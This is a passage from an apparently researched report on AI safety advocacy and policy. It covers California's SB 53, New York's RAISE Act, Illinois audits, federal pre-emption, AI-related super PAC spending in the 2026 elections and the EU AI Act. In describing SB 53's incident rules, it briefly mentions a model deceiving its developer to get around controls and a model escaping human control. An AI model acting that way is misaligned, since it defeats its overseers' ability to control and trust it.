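Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025 as a much smaller bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* describes an early version that protected whistleblowers and set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers that had also been part of SB 1047. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 1047, also sponsored SB 53, and the Secure AI Project, another AI safety group, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor. The Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 in May, before senators had seen its main provisions, though the vote is sometimes taken as a sign that SB 53 was uncontroversial.

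Wiener amended SB 53 in July, after the expert report came out. Encode AI (2025) welcomed the amendments as a way to put the experts' recommendations into law and called the approach "trust-but-verify". The sponsors now wanted companies to publish what they were doing to prevent catastrophic harm, rather than have a general duty to prevent it.

Most of the final law's duties apply to developers that have trained a model above the 10²⁶ threshold and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. They must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring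 more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, certain autonomous crimes or an escape from human control.

Any developer above the computing threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If lives are in imminent danger, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most types of incident count only if somebody has been hurt. If an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026 injured nobody and caused less than $1 billion in damage, it would qualify only if the model had also deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that raised catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

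Opponents won further cuts in the last weeks. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing on 11 September, lists amendments made "to address opposition concerns". Wiener removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. He also raised the $100 million revenue threshold and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The amendments took away the attorney general's power to change which developers the law covers and barred cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

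Anthropic supported SB 53 and told the committee that it avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047 and would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many competitors already followed. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet asked for more changes, including 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty. They also complained that the revenue threshold exempted smaller developers of dangerous models, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Yet raising the threshold had been one of the concessions to the bill's opponents.

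The committee's list of supporters has 56 entries, three of which are versions of Encode's name. It includes AI safety groups, unions, privacy campaigners, parents' organisations and a few businesses. A coalition this broad makes it harder for opponents to present a bill as the project of a few people worried about extinction. The Canadian rights groups and AI safety groups made some of the same demands in 2025, but they had no common bill to support.

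The Assembly passed SB 53 on 12 September. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) gives the vote as 45 to 7, while FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* lists 59 members in favour. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September and called it a blueprint for other states.

Governor Newsom's veto message for SB 1047 does not explain well why he later signed SB 53. He had criticised SB 1047 for ignoring smaller models, yet SB 53 reserves its main duties for an even narrower group of large companies. The change that mattered was that SB 53 requires less of those companies.

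### The two bills compared

The table compares SB 1047 as the legislature passed it with SB 53 as Newsom signed it. It draws on the committee analyses and Calvin's summary.

| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Publish and follow one | Publish and follow one | Kept |
| Public computing cluster | Plan for CalCompute | Plan for CalCompute | Kept |
| Risk assessment before release | Test whether the model could cause critical harm | Summarise whatever assessments the company's own framework requires | Weakened |
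| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | Weakened |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks | Weakened |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | Weakened |
| Duty of care | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | None | Dropped |
| Limit on release | No release if an unreasonable risk remains | None | Dropped |
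| Shutdown | Be able to shut the model down | None | Dropped |
| Independent audits | Required | None, but disclose any use of outside evaluators | Dropped |
| Regulator | A board able to update the bill's scope | None, but a state department advises the legislature | Dropped |
| Computing clusters | Check customers who could train a large model | None | Dropped |

If each of the 12 provisions counts as 1 when kept, ½ when weakened and 0 when dropped, the sponsors' preference attainment is 2 + (4 × ½) = 4 out of 12, or 33%. It is 17% if only the two kept provisions count, and 50% if the four weakened ones count in full.

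These figures probably make the sponsors look more successful than they were. The six dropped provisions include the ones that could have stopped a company from releasing a model, and the table gives CalCompute the same weight as the duty of care. On the other hand, the table leaves out what SB 53 added, such as the reports on internal use and a ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk. SB 53's penalties are also stronger in one way, because the attorney general can seek them as soon as a large company fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework. Those in SB 1047 could have reached at least $10 million for a model costing $100 million, but only after harm or an imminent threat.

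The result also depends on the starting point. California had no such law before SB 1047, so the starting score is 0 and the Schneider and Baltz measure gives |12 − 0| − |12 − 4| = 4. But by July 2025 the governor had an expert report recommending much of what survived. If that report is the starting point, the sponsors gained little and lost the audits. This second comparison is less fair because the report was connected to the sponsors' own work, as Newsom commissioned it after vetoing their bill.

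### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, both Democrats, wrote the New York bill. According to Longterm Wiki's *S6953B / A6453B*, it passed 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. The bill required the largest developers to have safety plans and to report incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

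In New York, a governor can agree to sign a bill if the legislature promises to amend it soon afterwards. Governor Kathy Hochul used this procedure to ask for what City & State (2025) called a "complete rewrite" of the RAISE Act. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025), citing people who had seen the document, reported that she had crossed out the text and replaced it with wording almost identical to SB 53. She reportedly threatened a veto if the legislators refused (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026).

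Technology lobbyists had argued that states should have uniform rules, and they could now use SB 53 as the model. Non-profits had backed the bill in California, but in New York the industry promoted it as an alternative to a stronger one.

Bores and Gounardes kept the 72-hour deadline from their version, although opponents had pressed for 15 days. But the penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million, and softer wording limited mandatory reporting to more serious failures, according to the New York Law Journal (2025). Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, soon after President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws. She signed the promised amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

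Both sides could claim success. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that lobbyists had brought the act closer to SB 53, while Bores said he and his allies had defeated "last-ditch attempts from AI oligarchs" to destroy it. Gounardes's press release, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), claimed victory over "millions in lobbying" by large technology firms. Bores said he, Gounardes and Hochul negotiated the final compromise. This makes the non-profits' influence harder to trace than in California, where the bill analyses name the sponsors.

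### Illinois and the return of audits

Illinois went further on audits than California or New York. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, legislators took much of it from SB 53 and the RAISE Act but added annual audits by an independent third party. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the audits apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue and begin in 2028. The maximum penalties are the same as New York's.

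TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless supported the bill, according to the Springfield Business Journal. It passed the House unanimously, and the Daily Herald reports that only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it.

The audits check only whether a company has complied with its own published standards, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights explains in *Show Your Work* (2026). A company with low standards can therefore pass. But an auditor can find out that a company has not done what it promised, which is usually impossible to tell from its website.

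In September 2026, Newsom signed two California bills on AI auditing that OpenAI and Anthropic backed. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a framework for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* describes them as "effectively super-auditors", able to judge whether a system does more than the law requires. AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

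Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, sponsored SB 813. Several AI safety groups supported the bill, and technology trade associations opposed it. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, published by his office, Senator Jerry McNerney presented the law as a response to Washington's failure to assess the risks. The law partly meets TechNet's objection in Illinois, since auditors will have state standards to work to. But it sets up a system of auditors without making companies use them, whereas the audit clause that Wiener removed from SB 53 would have required companies to do so.

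In both states, OpenAI and Anthropic took a different side from the trade associations, so a study that treated "industry" as one actor would have to count the same bill as both a win and a loss for it.

### Did the sponsors win?

The sponsors of SB 53 proposed the law, and two other large states partly copied it. Sceptics say that companies accepted only what they were already doing. Anthropic told the Assembly committee nearly the same thing, and a release from Senator Scott Wiener's office said that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments" by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

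The sceptics are right about most of the content of SB 53, but that does not explain why companies accepted it. The Assembly committee had said much the same about the risk assessments in SB 1047, yet OpenAI fought that bill. The more important difference was who would judge whether a company's precautions were good enough. SB 1047 would have let a court decide that a developer had not taken reasonable care, whereas SB 53 lets the company write the standard and has the state check whether the company has kept to it.

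Making a voluntary practice compulsory still has some value. Anthropic argued that without a law, companies with increasingly powerful models could face growing pressure to cut back their safety work and disclosures to compete. SB 53 only partly prevents this, because a company can lower its standards as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. However, it cannot legally ignore the framework it has published or stop publishing one.

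It is harder to judge whether California would have passed such a law without the sponsors. Wiener was interested in the subject before SB 1047. He had proposed an outline bill, SB 294, in September 2023, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. He could also draw on other models, including the EU's AI Act, which the Assembly committee named as an inspiration for SB 53. Several companies had published safety policies by then, so a transparency law was an obvious proposal.

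The sequence of events is still stronger evidence of the sponsors' influence than anything AIGS or ControlAI can show for their own. The sponsors helped write a bill that both chambers passed, and the governor had to explain publicly why he vetoed it. In his explanation he committed to an alternative. He appointed experts to recommend one, and the sponsors returned with a bill that followed their advice. Official documents record each of these steps, but not what the sponsors contributed to individual clauses or how much harder it would have been for Wiener to pass either bill with only his own staff.

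## Federal pre-emption of state AI laws and the 2026 US elections

While states wrote AI safety laws, technology companies and investors asked Congress for pre-emption, a federal rule that prevents states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. They argued that a company should not have to follow 50 sets of rules. Opponents replied that Congress had no comparable rules to replace the state ones. Congress has not passed a pre-emption law so far, and both sides spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 congressional elections.

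### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. Republican leaders were using reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need. They could therefore pass the moratorium without Democratic votes, and did not need to offer Democrats a federal safety law in return.

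State officials opposed the clause to defend their own powers. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress in May, 260 state legislators followed in June, and 17 Republican governors joined them shortly before the vote. Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media warned that states would be unable to protect children from chatbots and sexual deepfakes. Unions, including the Teamsters, wanted states to remain free to regulate AI at work. AI safety groups such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbied to save the state bills on frontier AI, when neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act was yet law.

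Concern about child safety was decisive in defeating the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator who had long worked on children's online safety, agreed with Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate in the Senate, to shorten it to five years and exempt child-safety laws. Critics said the exemption was too weak because it did not cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day and moved to delete the whole clause. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025 (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

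The margin overstates the opposition to the moratorium. Once the deal had failed, the moratorium's supporters gained nothing by voting to keep it, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. AI safety groups got everything they wanted, but the sequence of events suggests that more of the credit belongs to child-safety groups, whose concerns Blackburn shared, and to Republican governors, who made it easier for Republican senators to oppose their leaders.

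### An executive order instead of a law

Republicans tried again that autumn to pre-empt state AI laws. In November, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that they were circulating new wording in Congress, which they hoped to add to the annual defence bill. State officials and advocacy groups objected again, and congressional leaders left the wording out of the bill.

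President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. He told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. He also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of the money in a federal broadband programme. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, sought comments on a policy statement that some state AI laws are invalid because they conflict with federal regulation.

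The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a rights group, contested each step. Its director, Alan Butler, argued that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, and EPIC later said the same of the commission, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The objection is strong because a state law normally gives way only to a valid federal law or regulation, and an executive order is neither. A state may still back down to avoid a lawsuit or the loss of federal money.

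Lawsuits may have led Colorado to weaken its AI law. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement before any court had ruled. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". But Polis had expressed doubts about the original act when he signed it, so he might have accepted a weaker law without the lawsuits.

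### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a narrower bargain. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought their draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". Obernolte and Trahan introduced the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act. It covers only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold California uses.

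The July version would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The bill expressly preserves state protections for minors, general laws that also apply to AI, and rules for companies and people who use AI systems. It therefore spares most of what child-safety groups had defended in 2025 and restricts what AI safety groups had won. If Congress had passed it in that form, AI safety groups might have lost some of their most useful allies.

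CCIA, a trade association that opposed SB 1047 in California, leads much of the industry's case for a national standard. It estimates that pre-emption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, almost entirely from taxes on the growth it expects from faster AI adoption. This estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. Its count of state AI bills is better evidence. Legislators introduced 1,134 in 2025 and enacted 131, though many would not have applied to frontier developers.

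CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, also argues that small firms suffer most from inconsistent rules. In a debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he gave the example of states that require websites to verify users' ages while other rules restrict the data needed to do so. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that states had acted because Congress had not, and that they could test different approaches. He would let the federal government deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but would not let it bar states from legislating for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI."

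### The rival networks

The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025, weeks after the Senate vote. It wants light regulation and a national standard that overrides state laws. It followed the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency industry super PAC, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Fairshake had built up a very large fund, used it against candidates who favoured regulation, and supported possible allies in both parties. Leading the Future has a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican arm, American Mission. An allied 501(c)(4), Build American AI, campaigns on the same issue without naming its donors.

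Donations to both parties annoyed the White House, even though it also wanted pre-emption. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* cites a person familiar with Trump's thinking, who called the hiring of a Democratic strategist "a slap in the face".

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one, founded Public First to back candidates who want to regulate AI (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). Carson had already lobbied against the moratorium as head of Americans for Responsible Innovation. The parent organisation, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) with three super PACs. Public First is bipartisan, Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans.

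The Guardrails Alliance joined them in June 2026, explicitly to counter industry groups. Its backers include union members, AI safety researchers, progressives, current and former OpenAI employees, and a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (Arizona Capitol Times, 2026). It had raised $11.7 million by October, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026). Public First mostly supported candidates it liked, while the Guardrails Alliance also attacked industry-backed candidates.

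### What Leading the Future really had

Published figures for Leading the Future's money range from about $50 million to $140 million, partly because they measure different things. The most reliable figures come from reports to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), because a super PAC faces legal penalties for false statements in them.

The super PAC Leading the Future declared receipts of $50.3 million up to 31 December 2025 in its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026). Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million, which the report attributes equally to its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. Perplex AI, a company connected to the AI search firm Perplexity, gave $100,000, and the remainder was bank interest. Leading the Future had $39.3 million left at the end of the year.

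The network claimed to have raised much more. According to NOTUS, it said that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, April 2026) reported a newer claim of more than $140 million. These totals included affiliated non-profits, which do not report all their income to the FEC. Some of the money seems to have been promised rather than paid. Popular Information had credited the two investors with $50 million and Brockman with another $50 million, but only half of each sum had reached the super PAC by the end of 2025.

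Andreessen and Horowitz paid the second half of their contribution in February 2026. By 31 March Leading the Future had raised $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which uses FEC data. Brockman planned to give a second $25 million but withdrew it after OpenAI employees revolted. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White, puts the whole super PAC network's receipts at $80.8 million, the best figure for money that outsiders can trace. If the claimed $140 million included Brockman's planned second gift, about $34 million is still unexplained. That money may have gone to Build American AI or never arrived.

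Public First presents a similar problem, because Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) repeats the group's own figure through the end of June, and only part of that money appears in election filings. The table separates the claims from the records. Independent expenditures are payments for advertising and other messages for or against a candidate, made without coordinating with any campaign.

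| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised, by its own account | More than $140 million | $80 million by June 2026 |
| Super PAC receipts in FEC data | $80.8 million | At least $12.9 million |
| Independent expenditures in FEC data | $37.3 million | At least $23.3 million |
| Total election spending in press reports | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own account |

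The FEC figures for Public First come from an undated Citation Needed page and may be incomplete. The group's recorded spending exceeds its receipts, probably because super PACs must report advertising within days but can report donations months later. The totals in the bottom row come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. They probably include grants, staff and issue advertising, which do not count as independent expenditures.

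### Anthropic's $20 million

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million on condition that the group did not use it to influence federal elections. The group could spend the gift on activities such as educating the public about AI policy, but could not pass it to its super PACs.

By the spring of 2026, Public First Action had nevertheless sent those super PACs at least $5.5 million. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* concluded that this money must have come from other donors, whose names are not public. The super PACs' reports list only Public First Action as the donor, so the $5.5 million was dark money. The final amount of dark money may be much larger, since the super PACs went on to spend more than four times that sum.

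Anthropic's condition also restricts less than it appears to. Suppose a group needs $20 million for public education and $10 million for elections, but has raised only $20 million from ordinary donors. If a company then gives it $20 million for education only, the group can use that gift for all its education work and spend the ordinary donors' money on elections. The gift lets the group spend more on elections even though none of the company's money reaches a candidate. Outsiders cannot tell how far this happened at Public First Action.

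Axios reported on 30 June that Anthropic had given nothing more. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* later said that half of the $80 million came from the company, which would imply another $20 million. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First network, according to Sledge.

Transformer, a publication about the politics of AI, called Public First Action's secrecy about some of its donors ironic, because the group lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its main AI policy issue. Its opponent, Leading the Future, named the donors to its super PACs, although its affiliate Build American AI also keeps its donors secret. At the time, however, Public First Action was the only AI-related 501(c)(4) passing money to super PACs.

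Public First Action declined to discuss its donors as a matter of policy. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who had openly given one of its super PACs $500,000, said the arrangement "seems pretty standard". He wanted to counteract the industry's political spending, especially Leading the Future's. Transformer also acknowledged that AI companies' disclosures help the public judge whether a product is dangerous, whereas donor disclosures help it guard against corruption.

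A common practice can still be inconsistent with a group's principles. A better defence of accepting secret donations is that a group may lose if it alone refuses them, and that it can follow the current rules while asking for stricter ones. But Public First Action did not need secret donors to compete, because Cohen, the Anthropic researcher Jan Leike and four other individuals gave to its super PACs under their own names.

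The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog that favours stricter campaign-finance rules, objects to both networks. In *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), it counted more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors, including Anthropic, to industry-linked super PACs and dark money groups, and argued that such sums drown out ordinary voters. On this view, Anthropic's support for regulation does not make its money less troubling, because the company would also be subject to the rules it wants.

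### Alex Bores and the other primaries

Sledge found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who sought the Democratic nomination in the state's 12th congressional district. The winner of the Democratic primary in this Manhattan district can expect to win in November.

Leading the Future's first advertisement against Bores, in December 2025, accused him of empowering "dysfunctional bureaucrats" who would crush innovation and cost jobs. It also said that groups funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, a convicted fraudster, were backing him. Popular Information called the claim about his backers inaccurate. Bores had received donations from people associated with effective altruism, a movement that Bankman-Fried had supported before his arrest.

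Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against Bores. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), though Sledge's total implies about $13 million. The Guardrails Alliance added $285,000. On 23 June 2026 Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

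Leading the Future could claim to have beaten Bores, its most prominent target, but his supporters had spent considerably more than it had, so money alone does not explain his loss. The attack may have hurt Bores, but it did little for the policy that Leading the Future wanted, because the winner had not promised to leave AI companies alone.

Leading the Future's attacks on candidates who wanted regulation may have hurt it more than they helped. NDTV Profit connects the employis' revolt that stopped Brockman's second $25 million with the Bores race. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again. Public First Action's organisers told Axios that anger at the attacks had helped their fundraising. Jacob Eliosoff, a cryptocurrency investor, told Curi he had started donating because he feared that a rich and "ruthless" opponent would scare politicians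 into silence.

A super PAC can deter politicians without winning every race, as long as they believe that opposing it will hurt them politically. The evidence for this deterrence is mixed. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) found candidates who support AI regulation "far from silenced" after the June primaries, but nobody can count the candidates who privately decided to avoid the subject.

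Leading the Future did better in lower-profile primaries. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* lists four Texas Republicans who won or reached a runoff with $1.4 million in support from the group, and successes for the Illinois Democrat Melissa Bean and the North Carolina Republican Laurie Buckhout. In North Carolina, Public First spent more than $1.6 million supporting Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman who narrowly defeated a progressive challenger.

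Voters often could not tell that the advertising had anything to do with AI. American Mission's commercial for Chris Gober, one of the Texas Republicans, called him a "Trump conservative" and did not mention AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that super PACs linked to AI, with generic names such as Jobs and Democracy PAC, had spent more than $2.8 million on at least seven Texas candidates. Both networks wanted allies in Congress and used whatever message would elect them, so a win by a candidate they backed is poor evidence of what voters think about AI policy.

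### The general election of 3 November 2026

By November both networks had largely withdrawn from competitive races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Observers told him the networks had recognised how unpopular the industry had become, especially because of data centres. Leading the Future's explanation was that advertising works better in primaries, when voters know less about the candidates, according to TechCrunch as cited in UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

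Democrats won large majorities in both chambers. Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won seats, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit reported the results. Of the 17 candidates Public First backed, 10 won. The success rates are about 85% and 59%, but Leading the Future had chosen many candidates in safe seats.

Its largest spending in a competitive race was on Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. American Mission and a new affiliate, Building the Future, spent about $4.8 million on her, though other counts range from $4.1 million to $5.2 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", in a state that Trump had won by 18 percentage points in 2024. Two other candidates American Mission supported, Buckhout and Montana's Aaron Flint, also lost.

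The best-known winning candidates supported by Public First were Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who had worked on AI regulation in Colorado's legislature. The group transferred $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener. The Republicans it supported did less well, and several lost. Celeste Maloy of Utah, who won with its support, has introduced a bill on nuclear risks from AI.

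The Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against Flint and the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, and both lost. The group presented its campaign as targeting members of both parties (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). Some Democrats had warned that opposing their colleagues could elect Republicans less willing to regulate AI. That risk did not arise in Gomez's district because his opponent was also a Democrat.

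### Why a win is weak evidence of influence

A candidate who wins with a network's money might have won without it. If a super PAC backs 48 candidates, 40 of them in seats their party almost never loses, it can expect about 40 winners even if its advertisements persuade nobody. Leading the Future's 85% win rate may therefore reflect how well it predicted winners more than how many candidates won because of its support.

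National opinion makes the results even harder to interpret. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* describes a Democratic wave that reached Texas as well as South Carolina. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. The wave may have caused both Graham's defeat and the defeats of Public First's Republicans, even though the two networks wanted opposite things. For the same reason, Rutinel's victory does not prove that his record on AI or Public First's money won him the seat.

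Foushee won narrowly, so $1.6 million of advertising could have changed the result, although she also had the advantages of incumbency. Wiener was a well-known San Francisco politician long before Public First existed, so his own reputation is probably a better explanation for his result. To estimate the effect of money properly, a researcher would compare similar candidates in similar districts who differed mainly in whether a network had supported them, but there are too few close races here to do that.

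Helping a candidate win also does not guarantee that candidate's vote in Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation that the group's donors opposed. It also spent about $1.1 million backing Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who called for federal "guardrails". Public First's allies look more dependable, but mostly because it chose people, such as Wiener, who already agreed with it.

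Public opinion probably mattered more than either network's spending. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now fear those voters more than pro-AI money. AI safety groups can claim only limited credit, because many voters were angry about data centres and jobs, and those groups had done little of the campaigning on either issue.

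### Lobbying in Washington

Companies have a far greater advantage in lobbying than they had in the elections. US law requires organisations whose federal lobbying exceeds a threshold to report their spending every quarter. The Reform Compass' *Paying for Power* found that six AI and technology companies, including OpenAI, had 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026 and spent about $226,000 a day, or roughly $20 million over the quarter.

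At that rate, the six companies together would spend $1 million in less than five days. That is the most a charity using the spending test may spend on lobbying in a year. Groups organised as 501(c)(4)s have no such limit.

The comparison is rough because large technology companies also lobby on taxes, competition, trade and government contracts, and they do not report how much they spent on AI safety. The definitions of lobbying also differ, since federal disclosure rules cover many contacts with senior executive officials that do not count against a charity's limit. Even so, the difference is large enough to affect who gets heard. Companies can keep lobbyists in contact with many congressional offices, while a small AI safety group has to choose a few.

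In the elections, by contrast, AI safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million by mid-October, according to figures given to Curi. That is close to the $54 million or more that NDTV Profit reports for Leading the Future over the whole cycle. The gap was small because a few very rich donors can fund a super PAC, and the AI safety movement has some. It would have been wider if the industry had been united, but Anthropic funded the side that wanted regulation.

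### Pre-emption after the election

On 19 November 2026 Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would turn its pre-emption clause into a federal floor, pre-empting only state laws less protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

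This is much closer to what AI safety groups want, and the new Democratic majority is the most obvious reason for the change. A floor would let Illinois require audits, for example, if Congress required weaker ones or none. But somebody would have to decide whether a state law that is stricter in one respect and weaker in another counts as "more protective". The industry would also gain less from the deal, because companies would still have to follow any stricter state rules.

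Advocates of regulation also have new allies. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write AI bills. But Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) considers the scope and timing of any new law uncertain, because Republicans still hold the presidency. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need, and Trump could veto any bill that passes. If Congress again passes no law, the state laws will survive unless a court strikes them down, but AI safety groups will still have no federal law on frontier AI.

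## The EU AI Act, its code of practice and the 2026 amendments

The European Union has a law that binds developers of frontier AI across its whole market, which AI safety groups in Washington still lack. The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It regulates most AI by use, banning a few uses and setting strict duties for "high-risk" ones such as hiring and policing. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Non-profits had asked for those rules before ChatGPT existed. They had less success with the code of practice that spells the rules out, and by late 2025 they were trying to stop the EU from postponing other parts of the Act.

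### Where outsiders can act

Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law, and it usually consults the public first. Its 2020 consultation on AI received 1,216 contributions, according to *AI Regulation in the European Union* (2023), though 460 of them did not identify the type of sender. *Beyond Code* (Ki, Long and colleagues, 2024), a research report by students at the Geneva Graduate Institute, puts the number from civil society at 160, or about 13% of the total: 129 from non-governmental organisations, 22 from trade unions and 9 from consumer organisations.

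The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then amend the proposal separately. An advocacy group can offer wording to a member of the European Parliament (MEP), much as sponsors do in California. The Council is harder to reach because a group has to persuade ministries in several capitals. A government may also want to protect a company it regards as a national champion.

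Negotiators from the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the final text in closed meetings called trilogues. Outsiders often see the drafts only if somebody leaks them, so an advocacy group depends on negotiators who already share its aims.

Much of the Act's detail comes after the vote. The Commission asked two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards for high-risk systems. Industry representatives have significant influence in such bodies, while consumer advocates and other civil-society groups often go unheard, according to *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024). The Act also provides for a code of practice covering general-purpose models. National authorities and the AI Office, a unit of the Commission, enforce the Act. A group that wants to follow one demand from consultation to enforcement therefore needs someone who can work on it for five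 years or more.

### Binding rules for general-purpose models

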